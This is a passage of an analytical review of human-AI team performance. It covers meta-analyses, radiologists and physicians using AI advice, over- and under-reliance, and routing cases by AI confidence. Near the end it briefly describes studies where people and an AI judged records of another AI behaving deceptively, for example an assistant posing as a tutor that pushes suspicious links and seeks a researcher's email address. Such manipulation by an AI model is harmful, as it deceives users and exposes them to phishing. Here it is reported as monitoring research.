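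The confidence interval of −0.39 to −0.07 shows the uncertainty about the average of all such effects. A hospital would be seriously mistaken to read it as a forecast for its own radiologists, because the plausible range for a new case runs from a very large loss to a very large gain. Knowing whether the human or the AI is stronger improves the guess but leaves most of the uncertainty. Even among the comparisons in which the AI was stronger, I² was 98.1%. The hospital would learn more from scoring its own radiologists, its AI and the two together on a few hundred past scans.

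The average is fairly stable. Removing 11 extreme results changed it from −0.23 to −0.25, and leaving out any single comparison, experiment or paper kept it between −0.28 and −0.19.

However, the model leaves out one source of error. Vaccaro and colleagues weighted each comparison by how much its participants varied, but did not account for how many cases they judged. Some experiments used as many as 500 images and others as few as 15. An AI that is right 73% of the time has a standard error of 2 points on 500 images and 11 points on 15. In the smallest experiments, whether the human or the AI appeared stronger could easily depend on which images the researchers picked.

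### Explanations, confidence and publication bias

Developers often try to improve human review by showing people why the AI gave an answer or how confident it is. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of either. The average g against the better member was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them. It was −0.12 when people saw the AI's confidence and −0.29 when they did not.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to these features. The result for explanations gives some support to that advice, since the two averages are almost the same. The result for confidence is less clear. The teams that saw it did better by 0.17, about three quarters of the overall loss, which would matter if the difference were real. Both results also pool experiments that differ in many other ways. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied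 but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-analysed the same studies and found signs that explanations help when people also learn the right answers.

A pooled average can mislead if journals prefer certain results. Researchers usually check whether small studies, whose results vary most by chance, report larger effects than big ones. If they do, small studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant sign of this for complementarity (p = 0.44 on one test and 0.12 on another). They add that journals would probably favour gains from collaboration, which would make the true loss larger than the one they found.

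For augmentation, both tests did find the pattern (p = 0.002 and p < 0.001). Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for it, so the 0.64 may be too high. They suspect the test results differ because researchers and journals mostly care whether AI helps people, and so select for that result. The tests cannot detect bias in what researchers choose to study, and laboratory tasks may not resemble those organisations use AI for.

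### Newer AI systems

Human-AI teams did better in the review's more recent experiments. The average g against the better member was −0.56 for experiments published in 2020, −0.47 for 2021, 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for the first half of 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues call this a possible sign of progress.

The type of AI also mattered. Comparisons that used simple models averaged −0.59, while those that used deep learning, which relies on large neural networks, averaged −0.02 (−0.27 to 0.24). In another 65 comparisons, the experimenters supplied the "AI" advice themselves instead of using a working model. A reader in 2023 might reasonably have expected the losses to disappear as deep learning replaced simpler models.

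Human-AI teams still did worse on average than the better of the human or AI alone after generative AI arrived. The 2026 AutoAnalysis review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which used an almost entirely different set of studies, found an average g of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) for this comparison. Augmentation was 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), similar to the earlier 0.64. The gap between −0.35 and the earlier −0.23 is about the size of its standard error, so we can't conclude that teams have got worse. But the new estimate is good evidence that generative AI had not already solved the problem.

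AutoAnalysis includes 1,955 comparisons, but the new estimate uses only the 54 experiments that scored the AI alone. Removing eight with unusual results reduced the loss to −0.20, which was still significant. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers. When a second AI model checked samples of 30 papers, it agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the final inclusion decisions, and it found no wrong numbers among those extracted. The researchers' own checks were small, and they acknowledge that different models can make the same mistakes.

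AutoAnalysis also revisits two of the earlier null results. Teams did better relative to their better member when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work (p = 0.031), and explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat these findings as leads for future experiments. The explanations result compares teams with people alone, so it doesn't show whether explanations help a team beat the AI.

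AutoAnalysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the systems in it are older than those now on sale. Stronger models will more often outperform the people they work with, and in the 2024 review, teams did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two. It is therefore reasonable to expect further losses on decision tasks, unless people get better at telling when the AI is wrong.

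### Doctors working with AI

Several recent reviews pool studies of doctors, but only some compare the team with AI alone. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 studies with 498 physicians. Physicians helped by a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, diagnosed more accurately than those without it, with a g of 0.20 (0.12 to 0.29). An update covering 42 studies up to June 2026 found a g of 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27), according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026).

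Both figures measure augmentation, so they cannot show whether the doctors improved on the model's own diagnoses.

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also used unaided clinicians as its main baseline. In the two studies it pooled for diagnostic accuracy, clinicians with a language model gave the right answer 1.59 times as often as clinicians without one, but the interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, so it is compatible with either a large loss or a large gain. On scores that combined diagnosis and treatment, also from two studies, the gain was 4.9 points (0.7 to 9.1), and the range predicted for a new study ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Some of the studies also tested the AI alone, and Wang and colleagues found that the teams did not consistently beat it.

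*Comparing artificial intelligence and healthcare professional performance in surgical and interventional video* directly compares AI-assisted professionals with AI alone in analyzing video from surgery and similar procedures. It covers AI for video analysis in general and pools results from 76 studies. *Sensitivity* is the share of real findings detected, and *specificity* is the share of negative cases correctly cleared. Professionals had 18% higher sensitivity and 5% higher specificity with AI assistance than without it. Compared with AI alone, assisted experts had 1% lower sensitivity (from 5% lower to 4% higher) and 3% higher specificity (from 3% lower to 8% higher), but neither difference was significant.

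In *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (2025), Liu, Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 52 clinical studies. AI could improve clinicians' performance, but the teams rarely outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they had to commit to a judgment before seeing the output.

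## When a person reviews the AI's answer

The pooled averages in the 2024 meta-analysis can't show how people reviewing a stronger AI's answers end up scoring lower than the AI alone. Experiments that record what people think before they see the AI's advice and what they answer afterwards come closer to showing this.

### From first view to final answer

A fact-checker who reviews the AI's verdict on a claim may first form their own view. They then read the verdict, perhaps with an explanation, weigh it against whatever else they know, and accept or override it. On true-or-false claims, the outcome depends mostly on what they do when their first view and the verdict differ.

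| First view | AI's verdict | If the fact-checker accepts the verdict | If the fact-checker keeps the first view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | The AI's error stands (over-reliance) | Correction |
| Wrong | Right | The AI's right answer stands | Introduced error (under-reliance) |

A fact-checker who skips the first step has no view of their own to compare with the AI's verdict, so they will probably accept a wrong verdict unless it looks odd. A hasty first view is a likely source of introduced errors. At the second step, a fluent explanation can make a wrong verdict look right. At the third, the fact-checker can give the verdict too much or too little weight, or count the same evidence twice.

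Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, measured what people do when they disagree with an AI. They used ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of cases the AI was right and the person was wrong, and people switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of those cases. In 13% of cases the person was right and the AI was wrong, and people kept their own answer in 80% of those cases.

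Those averages imply that in every 100 cases, people would correct about 10 of the AI's errors and introduce about 14 new ones. The team would score between 73% and 74%, better than the 69% for people working without the AI but three or four points below the AI alone. The averages cover very different tasks, and in some of the datasets the team did beat the AI.

Two faults could produce this loss: people may be too reluctant to take advice in general, or unable to tell good advice from bad. Berger and colleagues separate them with signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise. H is the rate at which people accept right advice that contradicts them, F is the rate at which they accept wrong advice that contradicts them, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

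d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where d′ measures the ability to tell right advice from wrong and c measures reluctance to accept any. With H at 34% and F at 20%, d′ is 0.43, which is low, and c is 0.63, which means people are reluctant.

The same formulas can be used to estimate how the team would do without this reluctance. If d′ stayed at 0.43, the team would do best by accepting about 91% of the right advice and 82% of the wrong advice. Per 100 cases, people would then correct 2.4 of the AI's errors and introduce 1.9 new ones, leaving the team half a percentage point above the AI alone. Persuading people to accept more advice could therefore recover the loss, but to clearly beat the AI, the team would need people who are better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

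### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance by itself cannot make a team score below the AI alone, because a reviewer who accepted every answer would get the same score as the AI. It can make the team score below the unaided person. A reviewer who ignored all advice would get the same score as an unaided person, so under-reliance by itself can leave the team far below the AI but not below the person. Whether over-reliance or under-reliance looks like the bigger problem therefore depends partly on whether the team is compared with the AI or with the unaided person.

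Dratsch and colleagues tested over-reliance by having 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the other 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

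The radiologists also under-relied on the "AI" a good deal. The inexperienced group gave a wrong rating to about one in five mammograms for which the suggestion was right. If their rates held across the last 40 mammograms, where the "AI" was right 70% of the time, they would have gained 6 points by correcting wrong suggestions and lost 14 by rejecting right ones, for a score of about 62%. The very experienced group would have scored about 71%. The study is strong evidence that wrong advice misleads radiologists, but the inexperienced group would have scored below the "AI" because it rejected so much right advice.

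*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* showed under-reliance more plainly. It tested whether AI advice helped five cardiologists recognise a dangerously narrowed heart valve on ultrasound. None of them consistently accepted the advice, and those who accepted more of it generally improved more. Only two improved significantly. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with an AI, measured both under-reliance and over-reliance. People missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI, and it misled them on 1.7%.

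The material shown alongside an AI's answer can affect how quickly and accurately people review it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes an experiment in which people checked answers that an AI had extracted from documents. Some had the full document, some had passages retrieved by a search tool, and some had a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People worked faster with the passages than with the full document, at comparable quality. They were also fast with the explanations, but they trusted them too much and were less accurate. A passage lets the reviewer check the AI's answer against the source, whereas an explanation is further advice that may also be wrong. Help also doesn't reliably work when the AI is wrong, which is when reviewers most need it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people were shown a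 model's two likeliest answers to questions it was unsure about. This raised their accuracy by 17 points when the model's own answer was right, but not significantly when it was wrong.

### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of the weighing step. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability that patients had various chest conditions. All of them saw the X-ray, and the experimenters varied whether they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The main results cover two broad conditions. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the experimenters based the answer key on the averaged judgments of five experienced chest specialists.

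The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.85, and an ideal combination of its predictions with the radiologists' would have scored 0.88. When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their own were on average 18% closer to the AI's, but no more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

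To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence by the rules of probability. In odds, those rules are simple. Someone who gives a condition a 20% chance puts the odds at 1 to 4. Evidence that is four times as likely to appear when the condition is present multiplies the odds by four, which makes them even, or 50%. The model allows people to give each source the wrong weight:

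log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds).

Correct weighting requires both b and d to be 1. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the correct weight. In the example, they would end up at about 30% instead of 50%. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting "automation neglect".

The AI sometimes made radiologists worse because they also made a second mistake, treating its prediction as independent of what they had already seen. Underweighting alone wastes information but doesn't cause this harm. Someone who only underweights good evidence still adjusts their judgment in the right direction, though by too little, so any decision they change is for the better.

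Suppose 15% of patients have a condition and the AI gives this patient a 30% chance of having it. On its own, the prediction is evidence for the condition. But the radiologist has already noticed a conspicuous shadow on the X-ray and raised their estimate because of it. If the AI usually gives much higher figures for patients who have both the shadow and the condition, 30% should make the radiologist less worried. A radiologist who ignores the fact that the AI's figure already reflects the shadow counts the shadow twice and becomes more worried.

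Ignoring the overlap would move the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In these, seeing the AI's prediction raised the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, the estimate would move in the right direction and not too far, and seeing the prediction lowered the error by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, the estimate would move in the right direction but may go too far, and the error rose by 0.032. Across all assessments, these effects almost cancel out. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have cut the average error by about 0.08, or roughly a third.

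Seeing the AI's prediction helped radiologists most when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and made their answers worse when the prediction was in the uncertain middle range. But in the cases where the prediction helped, the AI alone did better still. Agarwal and colleagues therefore find that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction.

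How many cases go to each depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. For one of the two conditions, if a radiologist's reading costs $10 and a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss is very expensive, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

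These results come from one algorithm, published in 2019, that reads only the X-ray. An AI that also used the clinical history would leave radiologists with less to add, and might overlap even more with what they know. Results also varied widely between radiologists, and 48% of them improved with the AI. But on average, the radiologists gained nothing from working with the AI, even though they knew things it did not, which is a common argument for human review.

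### Physicians and GPT-4

Chatbot trials differ from this kind of review at the second step because the physician decides what to ask. The answer the physician sees may therefore not be the one researchers score as "AI alone".

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases adapted from real patients. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group had written an answer scored the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the estimated difference was 2 points (−4 to 8).

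GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, and its estimated advantage over the unaided physicians was 16 points (confidence interval 2 to 30). This widely quoted result is based on 18 answers, from three runs on each of the six cases. Repeated runs show how much the model's answers vary on those cases, but little about how well it would do on others. Goh and colleagues treated all the runs as the work of a single participant, which helps explain the wide interval.

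The article reports a statistical test comparing GPT-4 alone with the unaided group but not with the assisted group. Its discussion still describes the model as significantly better than both groups of physicians, and later papers have repeated this. A rough calculation suggests that the lead over the assisted group is of borderline significance. GPT-4 scored 16 points higher than the unaided group, and the assisted group scored 2 points higher than the unaided group, so GPT-4 led the assisted group by about 14 points. If that lead is as uncertain as the 16-point one, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 28 points. GPT-4 probably did outscore the physicians who used it, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

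The researchers refined their prompt over several rounds, while a fifth of the physicians with access to GPT-4 had never used it before. Some of the gap may therefore come from physicians asking poor questions, and some from physicians ignoring good answers. The published scores can't separate the two, so even a large gap would not show that the physicians rejected good advice.

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports a similar trial that did compare assisted physicians with the AI alone. It tested 92 physicians on five cases about managing patients' care, such as choosing treatments and tests. Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, those without it 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. The estimated difference between the assisted physicians and GPT-4 alone was −0.9 points (−9.0 to 7.2), so the assisted physicians may have been noticeably better or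 worse than the model. GPT-4's score was based on 25 answers, five for each case. The marking scheme gave credit for correct points and deducted none for wrong ones, which favours long answers. Adjusting for length cut the physicians' gain from using GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A popular way to reduce over-reliance is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, which psychologists call *cognitive forcing*. This should ensure that people form their own view, and it lets researchers see which answers the advice changed. But it may also make people defend a wrong answer because they have already given it.

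In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether clinicians do better when they see the AI's analysis before or after giving their own answer. They used 70 clinicians and the same six cases as Goh and colleagues, and set up a version of GPT-4 to compare its analysis with the clinician's and comment on both. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85%, and those who answered first and then revised averaged 82%. The difference was not significant overall (−1.7 to 7.6 points), but clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (1.1 to 16).

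Both groups beat the 75% that clinicians scored before seeing any advice. When clinicians revised their answers, their score for the diagnosis and next steps rose 52 times and fell 12 times. These counts compare clinicians with their own first answers, so they show augmentation. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, which was higher than either group, but not significantly. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that this score came from 30 answers, five for each case, sampled from those the AI gave to clinicians who consulted it first.

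The trial also revealed an unexpected problem with judging first. Clinicians pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the model seems to have used them despite instructions to analyse the case independently. In a sample of cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the clinician's 48% of the time when the clinician's answer was in the chat, and 3% when it was not. Clinicians who asked for a second opinion were thus often given their own diagnoses again. For the two judgments to be independent, the AI must also answer without access to the person's answer.

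Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether people are better at noticing that an AI has stopped working if they give their own answer before seeing the AI's. The 48 participants were described as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The experimenters told them that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right on 90% of the recordings in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the fourth. In the last block, the experimenters also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign of malfunction. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own, and the other half answered first and could then revise.

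Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI, which was right 90% of the time. In the last block, the AI was always wrong, so every right answer was a correction. The participants scored 58 points higher than the AI in that block, but still did worse than people who judged the sounds without it.

Participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer did worse in the last block than those who saw it first, with 52% correct against 65%. Their unaided accuracy stayed roughly stable across the four blocks, so they were giving up right answers they had already written down. Participants' confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy made them doubt themselves first. After the experiment, only 12.5% mentioned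 unprompted that the AI had become less reliable.

These results don't establish that judging first does harm. The effect of the order changed significantly from block to block (p = 0.037), but there was no overall difference between the groups. The 12.5-point gap in the last block alone has a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 27 points, which includes zero. Testing people with an AI that is always wrong is also artificial. But clinicians also gained less from committing first in the review of 52 clinical studies, so the case for cognitive forcing in medicine looks weak.

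Independent judgments may be more useful if nobody has to revise them. Berger and colleagues propose a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. When Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure with the judgments in their ten datasets, it was 4.5 points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice (3.7 to 5.3).

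When the AI was right in a disagreement, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, about twice the rate at which people who saw its advice changed their minds. But the second person rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who saw the advice. Per 100 cases, that works out to about six of the AI's errors corrected and six new ones introduced, so the team is as accurate as the AI alone but no more accurate. The procedure also needs a second person for 22% to 49% of cases, and it depends on that person being competent. On fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time, some forms of AI advice worked better than this procedure.

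### Teams that beat both members

Some teams in which a person reviews the AI's answers do better than either the person or the AI alone. In an early example with language models, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022), people answered difficult exam questions and questions about long texts while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. On both tasks, they did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than people without it. The assistant was weak by current standards, so we can't infer much from the experiment about how much people would add to today's strongest models.

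*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent success. In a classroom experiment, 69 people played a game in which they repeatedly decided how much stock of a product to order. Orders took time to arrive, and some never did. The score was the player's profit as a share of what they would have made by meeting all demand with no stock left over. Each player had three products, with a different form of help for each.

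| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard ordering formula alone | 0.376 |
| Language model that sees the formula's advice | 0.482 |
| Person who sees the formula's advice | 0.466 |
| Person who sees the formula's and the language model's advice | 0.534 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four rounds | 0.464 |

In Baek and colleagues' study, people who saw the language model's advice and reasoning before deciding did best. They beat the better baseline, 0.484, by 0.05, or about 10% (p = 0.0001). Letting people guide the model every few rounds brought no such gain.

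The "human alone" in this comparison already had the formula's advice, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done without help. The results also differed between the three products. Baek and colleagues also measured the gain over a stricter baseline, the better of each person's own score and the language model's. The average gain was significantly above zero for only one product (0.048, interval 0.004 to 0.091). For the other two it was −0.012 and 0.022, and neither was significant.

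Baek and colleagues also estimate that at least 30% to 60% of people, depending on the product, did better with the language model than either they or it would have done alone. No one played the same product both with and without the model, so the estimate compares two groups. Suppose the better of the person's and the model's solo scores falls below some level for 80% of people, but the team's score does for only 20%. Then at least 60% of people must have gained from working with the model. The estimate uses the level at which this gap is widest. With about 21 people in each group, chance can produce a gap of nearly 20 percentage points, so the 60% estimate is good evidence that some people benefited, but the 30% estimate is much weaker evidence.

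The ways people improved on the model's orders are clearer. In one game, the formula kept counting lost orders as still on their way. The language model did not always detect this, so people ordered more. In summer, people ordered fewer blazers than the model suggested, and as autumn approached they ordered more than it suggested. They also tended to depart from its advice just after demand jumped.

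The team may have succeeded because its members were about equally good, at 0.466 and 0.482. Similar skill isn't required, though, because *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports gains with a much less evenly matched pair. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. Unaided reviewers did worse than the AI on every legal requirement they checked, but reviewers with the AI generally did better than either the AI or unaided reviewers. They adopted wrong advice in a few cases, but this hurt them less than correct advice helped by fixing their own mistakes.

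Reviewing an AI's advice may help when the reviewer has evidence that bears directly on whether that particular advice is wrong. A missing delivery shows the player that the formula's stock count is off, and a reviewer can check a legal requirement against the documents in the case. Private information alone is also not enough, since the radiologists had the clinical history and still didn't benefit from the AI. A patient's history rarely shows that an AI has misread an X-ray. The people listening to heart sounds never learned which of their answers were right. This explanation also fits Berger and colleagues' finding that people are poor at telling good advice from bad when they have little to go on except their first impression.

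This explanation is still a hypothesis, because the experiments differ in many other ways, including whether reviewers could learn from feedback. Testing it would require an experiment that keeps the task and the AI the same and varies only whether reviewers can check the advice.

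## When each case goes to either the person or the AI

Human reviewers often make mistakes when they have to decide whether to believe the AI. Routing removes that decision, because the person who receives a case usually answers it without seeing the AI's answer.

### How confidence-based routing works

In the newsroom, routing by the AI's confidence would have five steps.

1. The newspaper runs the AI several times on each claim. The commonest verdict becomes the AI's answer, and the share of runs that agree with it becomes the AI's confidence. Some developers instead ask the AI to state its confidence as a number.
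2. Using old claims with known answers, the newspaper corrects the confidence scale. If the AI was right on only 75% of the claims where its confidence was 90%, then 90% becomes 75%. This correction makes the AI better calibrated.
3. The newspaper uses the same old claims to find the confidence threshold that would have produced the most right verdicts.
4. On new claims, it accepts the AI's verdict above the threshold and sends the rest to its fact-checkers.
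5. Several fact-checkers judge each of those claims separately, and the majority verdict stands.

If q is the share of cases that go to people, and H_q and A_q are the accuracy of the people and the AI on those cases, then

T − A = q(H_q − A_q).

Routing beats the AI alone if people are more accurate than the AI on the cases they receive, however accurate they are on the rest. Suppose the AI alone would get 880 of the 1,000 claims right, and the fact-checkers alone would get 750. On the 150 claims the AI is least certain about, the AI would get 90 right and the fact-checkers 105. Sending those 150 claims to the fact-checkers raises the total from 880 to 895.

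Raising the threshold sends people more cases, but the AI is usually more accurate than people on the added ones. The best threshold is therefore the level of confidence at which people and the AI are equally accurate. If people's time is expensive, the newspaper should set the threshold lower.

Calibrating the AI's confidence helps mainly when the rule compares it with a person's. It doesn't change how a single threshold can divide the cases, because it leaves them ranked in the same order. A threshold is useful only if the AI's confidence is generally lower when it is wrong. Researchers measure this with the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Even with a perfect AUROC, sending cases to people would not help if they got the same ones wrong as the AI.

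### A gain on fact-checking

The AI in the Google DeepMind study was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Jain and colleagues had trained to check a sentence by searching the web, selecting quotes, explaining what they implied and giving a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each of the 1,918 sentences and discarded badly formatted runs, leaving about 33 per sentence. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the majority. The people were online workers with no special training in fact-checking, who gave each sentence 5.5 ratings on average.

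| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 that went to people |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone, majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Routing | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| Routing, with people shown evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

Voting raised people's accuracy from 75.1% for a single rater to 84.7% for the majority (a figure given in an appendix), which is still below the AI's. Routing worked because the AI's accuracy was 27 points lower on the 280 uncertain sentences than on the whole set, while people's was only 9 points lower.

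The gain of 1.6 points amounts to 30 more correct verdicts. The raters averaged about 25 ratings an hour, so the 280 sentences took about 60 hours of work, or two hours for each extra correct verdict.

Routing also kept people from correcting many of the AI's errors. The AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, and about 125 of those were among the 1,638 that people never received. Even if people had made no mistakes on their 280 sentences, the team would have scored only 93.5%.

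### A threshold chosen on the test data

Jain and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.62 because it was one of the few that gave the highest accuracy on the 1,918 sentences, and then reported the accuracy on those same sentences. They acknowledge that they did not use separate data to choose the threshold.

This can make routing look better than it is. Suppose people and the AI were equally accurate on every uncertain sentence, so that routing had no real benefit. As the threshold rises, each sentence on which they disagree is equally likely to add one right verdict to the team's total or remove one. The total drifts by chance, so a researcher who stops at its highest point will almost always report a gain. With 250 disagreements, that gain would average about 12 sentences, or 0.6 percentage points, and would reach 30 sentences or more about 6% of the time.

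The 250 is only an illustration, but it suggests that the true gain is probably smaller than 1.6 points. The advantage of 71.3% over 60.5% on the routed sentences may also be too large, because the threshold also determined which sentences were routed.

Two other results make it unlikely that the whole gain was luck. Routing beat the AI alone at a range of thresholds below 0.74, so the result does not depend on one lucky value. Jain and colleagues also collected new ratings later, and routing at 0.62 scored 90.3% with them. However, the later raters had more practice, and the sentences and the AI's answers were the same. If the AI did unusually badly on those 280 sentences by chance, that would have inflated the gain both times. A stronger test would use the old threshold on new sentences.

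### Helping people with the uncertain cases

People who receive the uncertain cases can still get help from the AI. Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of help, each with a separate group of about 72 raters, and compared them with a group that got no help. The table gives individual raters' average accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the ten groups.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All |
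|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row.) Search results with selected quotes were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters more when the AI was right, but lowered their accuracy by about 16 points when it was wrong.

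Showing a verdict with a confidence score also caused significant over-reliance, even though the scores were at most about 62% on these sentences. Showing a verdict alone did not, although accuracy was somewhat lower when the verdict was wrong. This is probably because raters have little reason to abandon their own view when they see only a verdict, whereas an argument or a percentage makes it look as if someone has already done the checking. A relevant quote, by contrast, can be useful even when the AI has misread it.

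Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Showing raters opposing arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", avoided over-reliance but did not help either. Raters who saw both scored 64.9%, perhaps because they had twice as much to read and ignored the arguments.

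Routing changes which form of help is best. At the rates in the table, showing the AI's reasoning and verdicts would beat showing only evidence if the AI were right more than about 74% of the time, but it was right only 60.5% of the time on the routed sentences. On sentences where the AI was more confident, Jain and colleagues found that some other forms of help worked better than evidence, but the AI alone did better still. A developer who tested the designs on all cases could therefore pick the wrong one for the cases that people receive.

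The 91.3% in the earlier table probably overstates what evidence adds. It comes from a later round open to previous participants, while the 89.3% comes from the first round. In the experiment that ran all the groups at the same time, evidence added 6 points to individual accuracy on the routed sentences. Between the two rounds, the accuracy of the majority vote on those sentences rose by 13 points. Practice may explain part of that rise. Evidence no longer helped once raters had become more skilled.

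### Fitting the threshold on separate data

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested routing on a much wider range of questions. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering factual knowledge, science, logic puzzles, long texts and deception by AI systems. They left one source out of the routing tests because the AI, GPT-5-mini, answered 98.3% of that source's questions correctly. They used 40% of the remaining questions to calibrate confidence and set thresholds, and measured accuracy on the other 952.

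The AI alone scored 68.9%, the majority vote of the people scored 49.9%, and the best routing rules scored 69.3%. The rules' gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone was four questions, too few to distinguish from chance in a study of this size. Three of the four were factual questions that people could look up online. The rules gave at least 93% of questions to the AI.

The people were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing would have scored only about 78%. The actual routing achieved less than a twentieth of that possible gain.

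Confidence was useless on the deception tasks, where people and the AI read records of another AI's behaviour and judged whether it was suspicious. One assistant, for example, posed as a tutor while trying to get the user to click a suspicious link. The AUROC was about 0.5 for every measure of confidence that Xu and colleagues tried. The AI was as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so calibration cannot help.

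Routing could have improved accuracy, because people and the AI made different mistakes on some of these tasks. In the tutoring conversations, people noticed social manipulation that the AI missed, such as attempts to obtain a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed technical threats that people missed, such as suspicious links. People were slightly more accurate overall (83.3%, against 81.7% for the AI), but accuracy with routing was 81.7%, the same as for the AI alone.

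### Suggested answers and subtasks

Xu and colleagues also tried two ways of helping people with the questions on which the AI was least confident. One, *top-2 assistance*, showed people the AI's two most likely answers. It raised individual accuracy on the 122 test questions from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%, mainly because people did better when the AI's own answer was right. When the AI's answer was wrong, people adopted a suggestion 61% of the time and were right in only 22% of those cases, compared with 29% when they rejected the suggestions. The best routed score stayed at 69.3% with top-2 assistance.

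In *subtask delegation*, the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones and answered them. It referred the smaller questions to a person when its confidence was below 80%, then combined all the answers into one. The table shows the number of correct answers by majority vote.

| Type of question | Questions | People unaided | With subtasks | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, with web search | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
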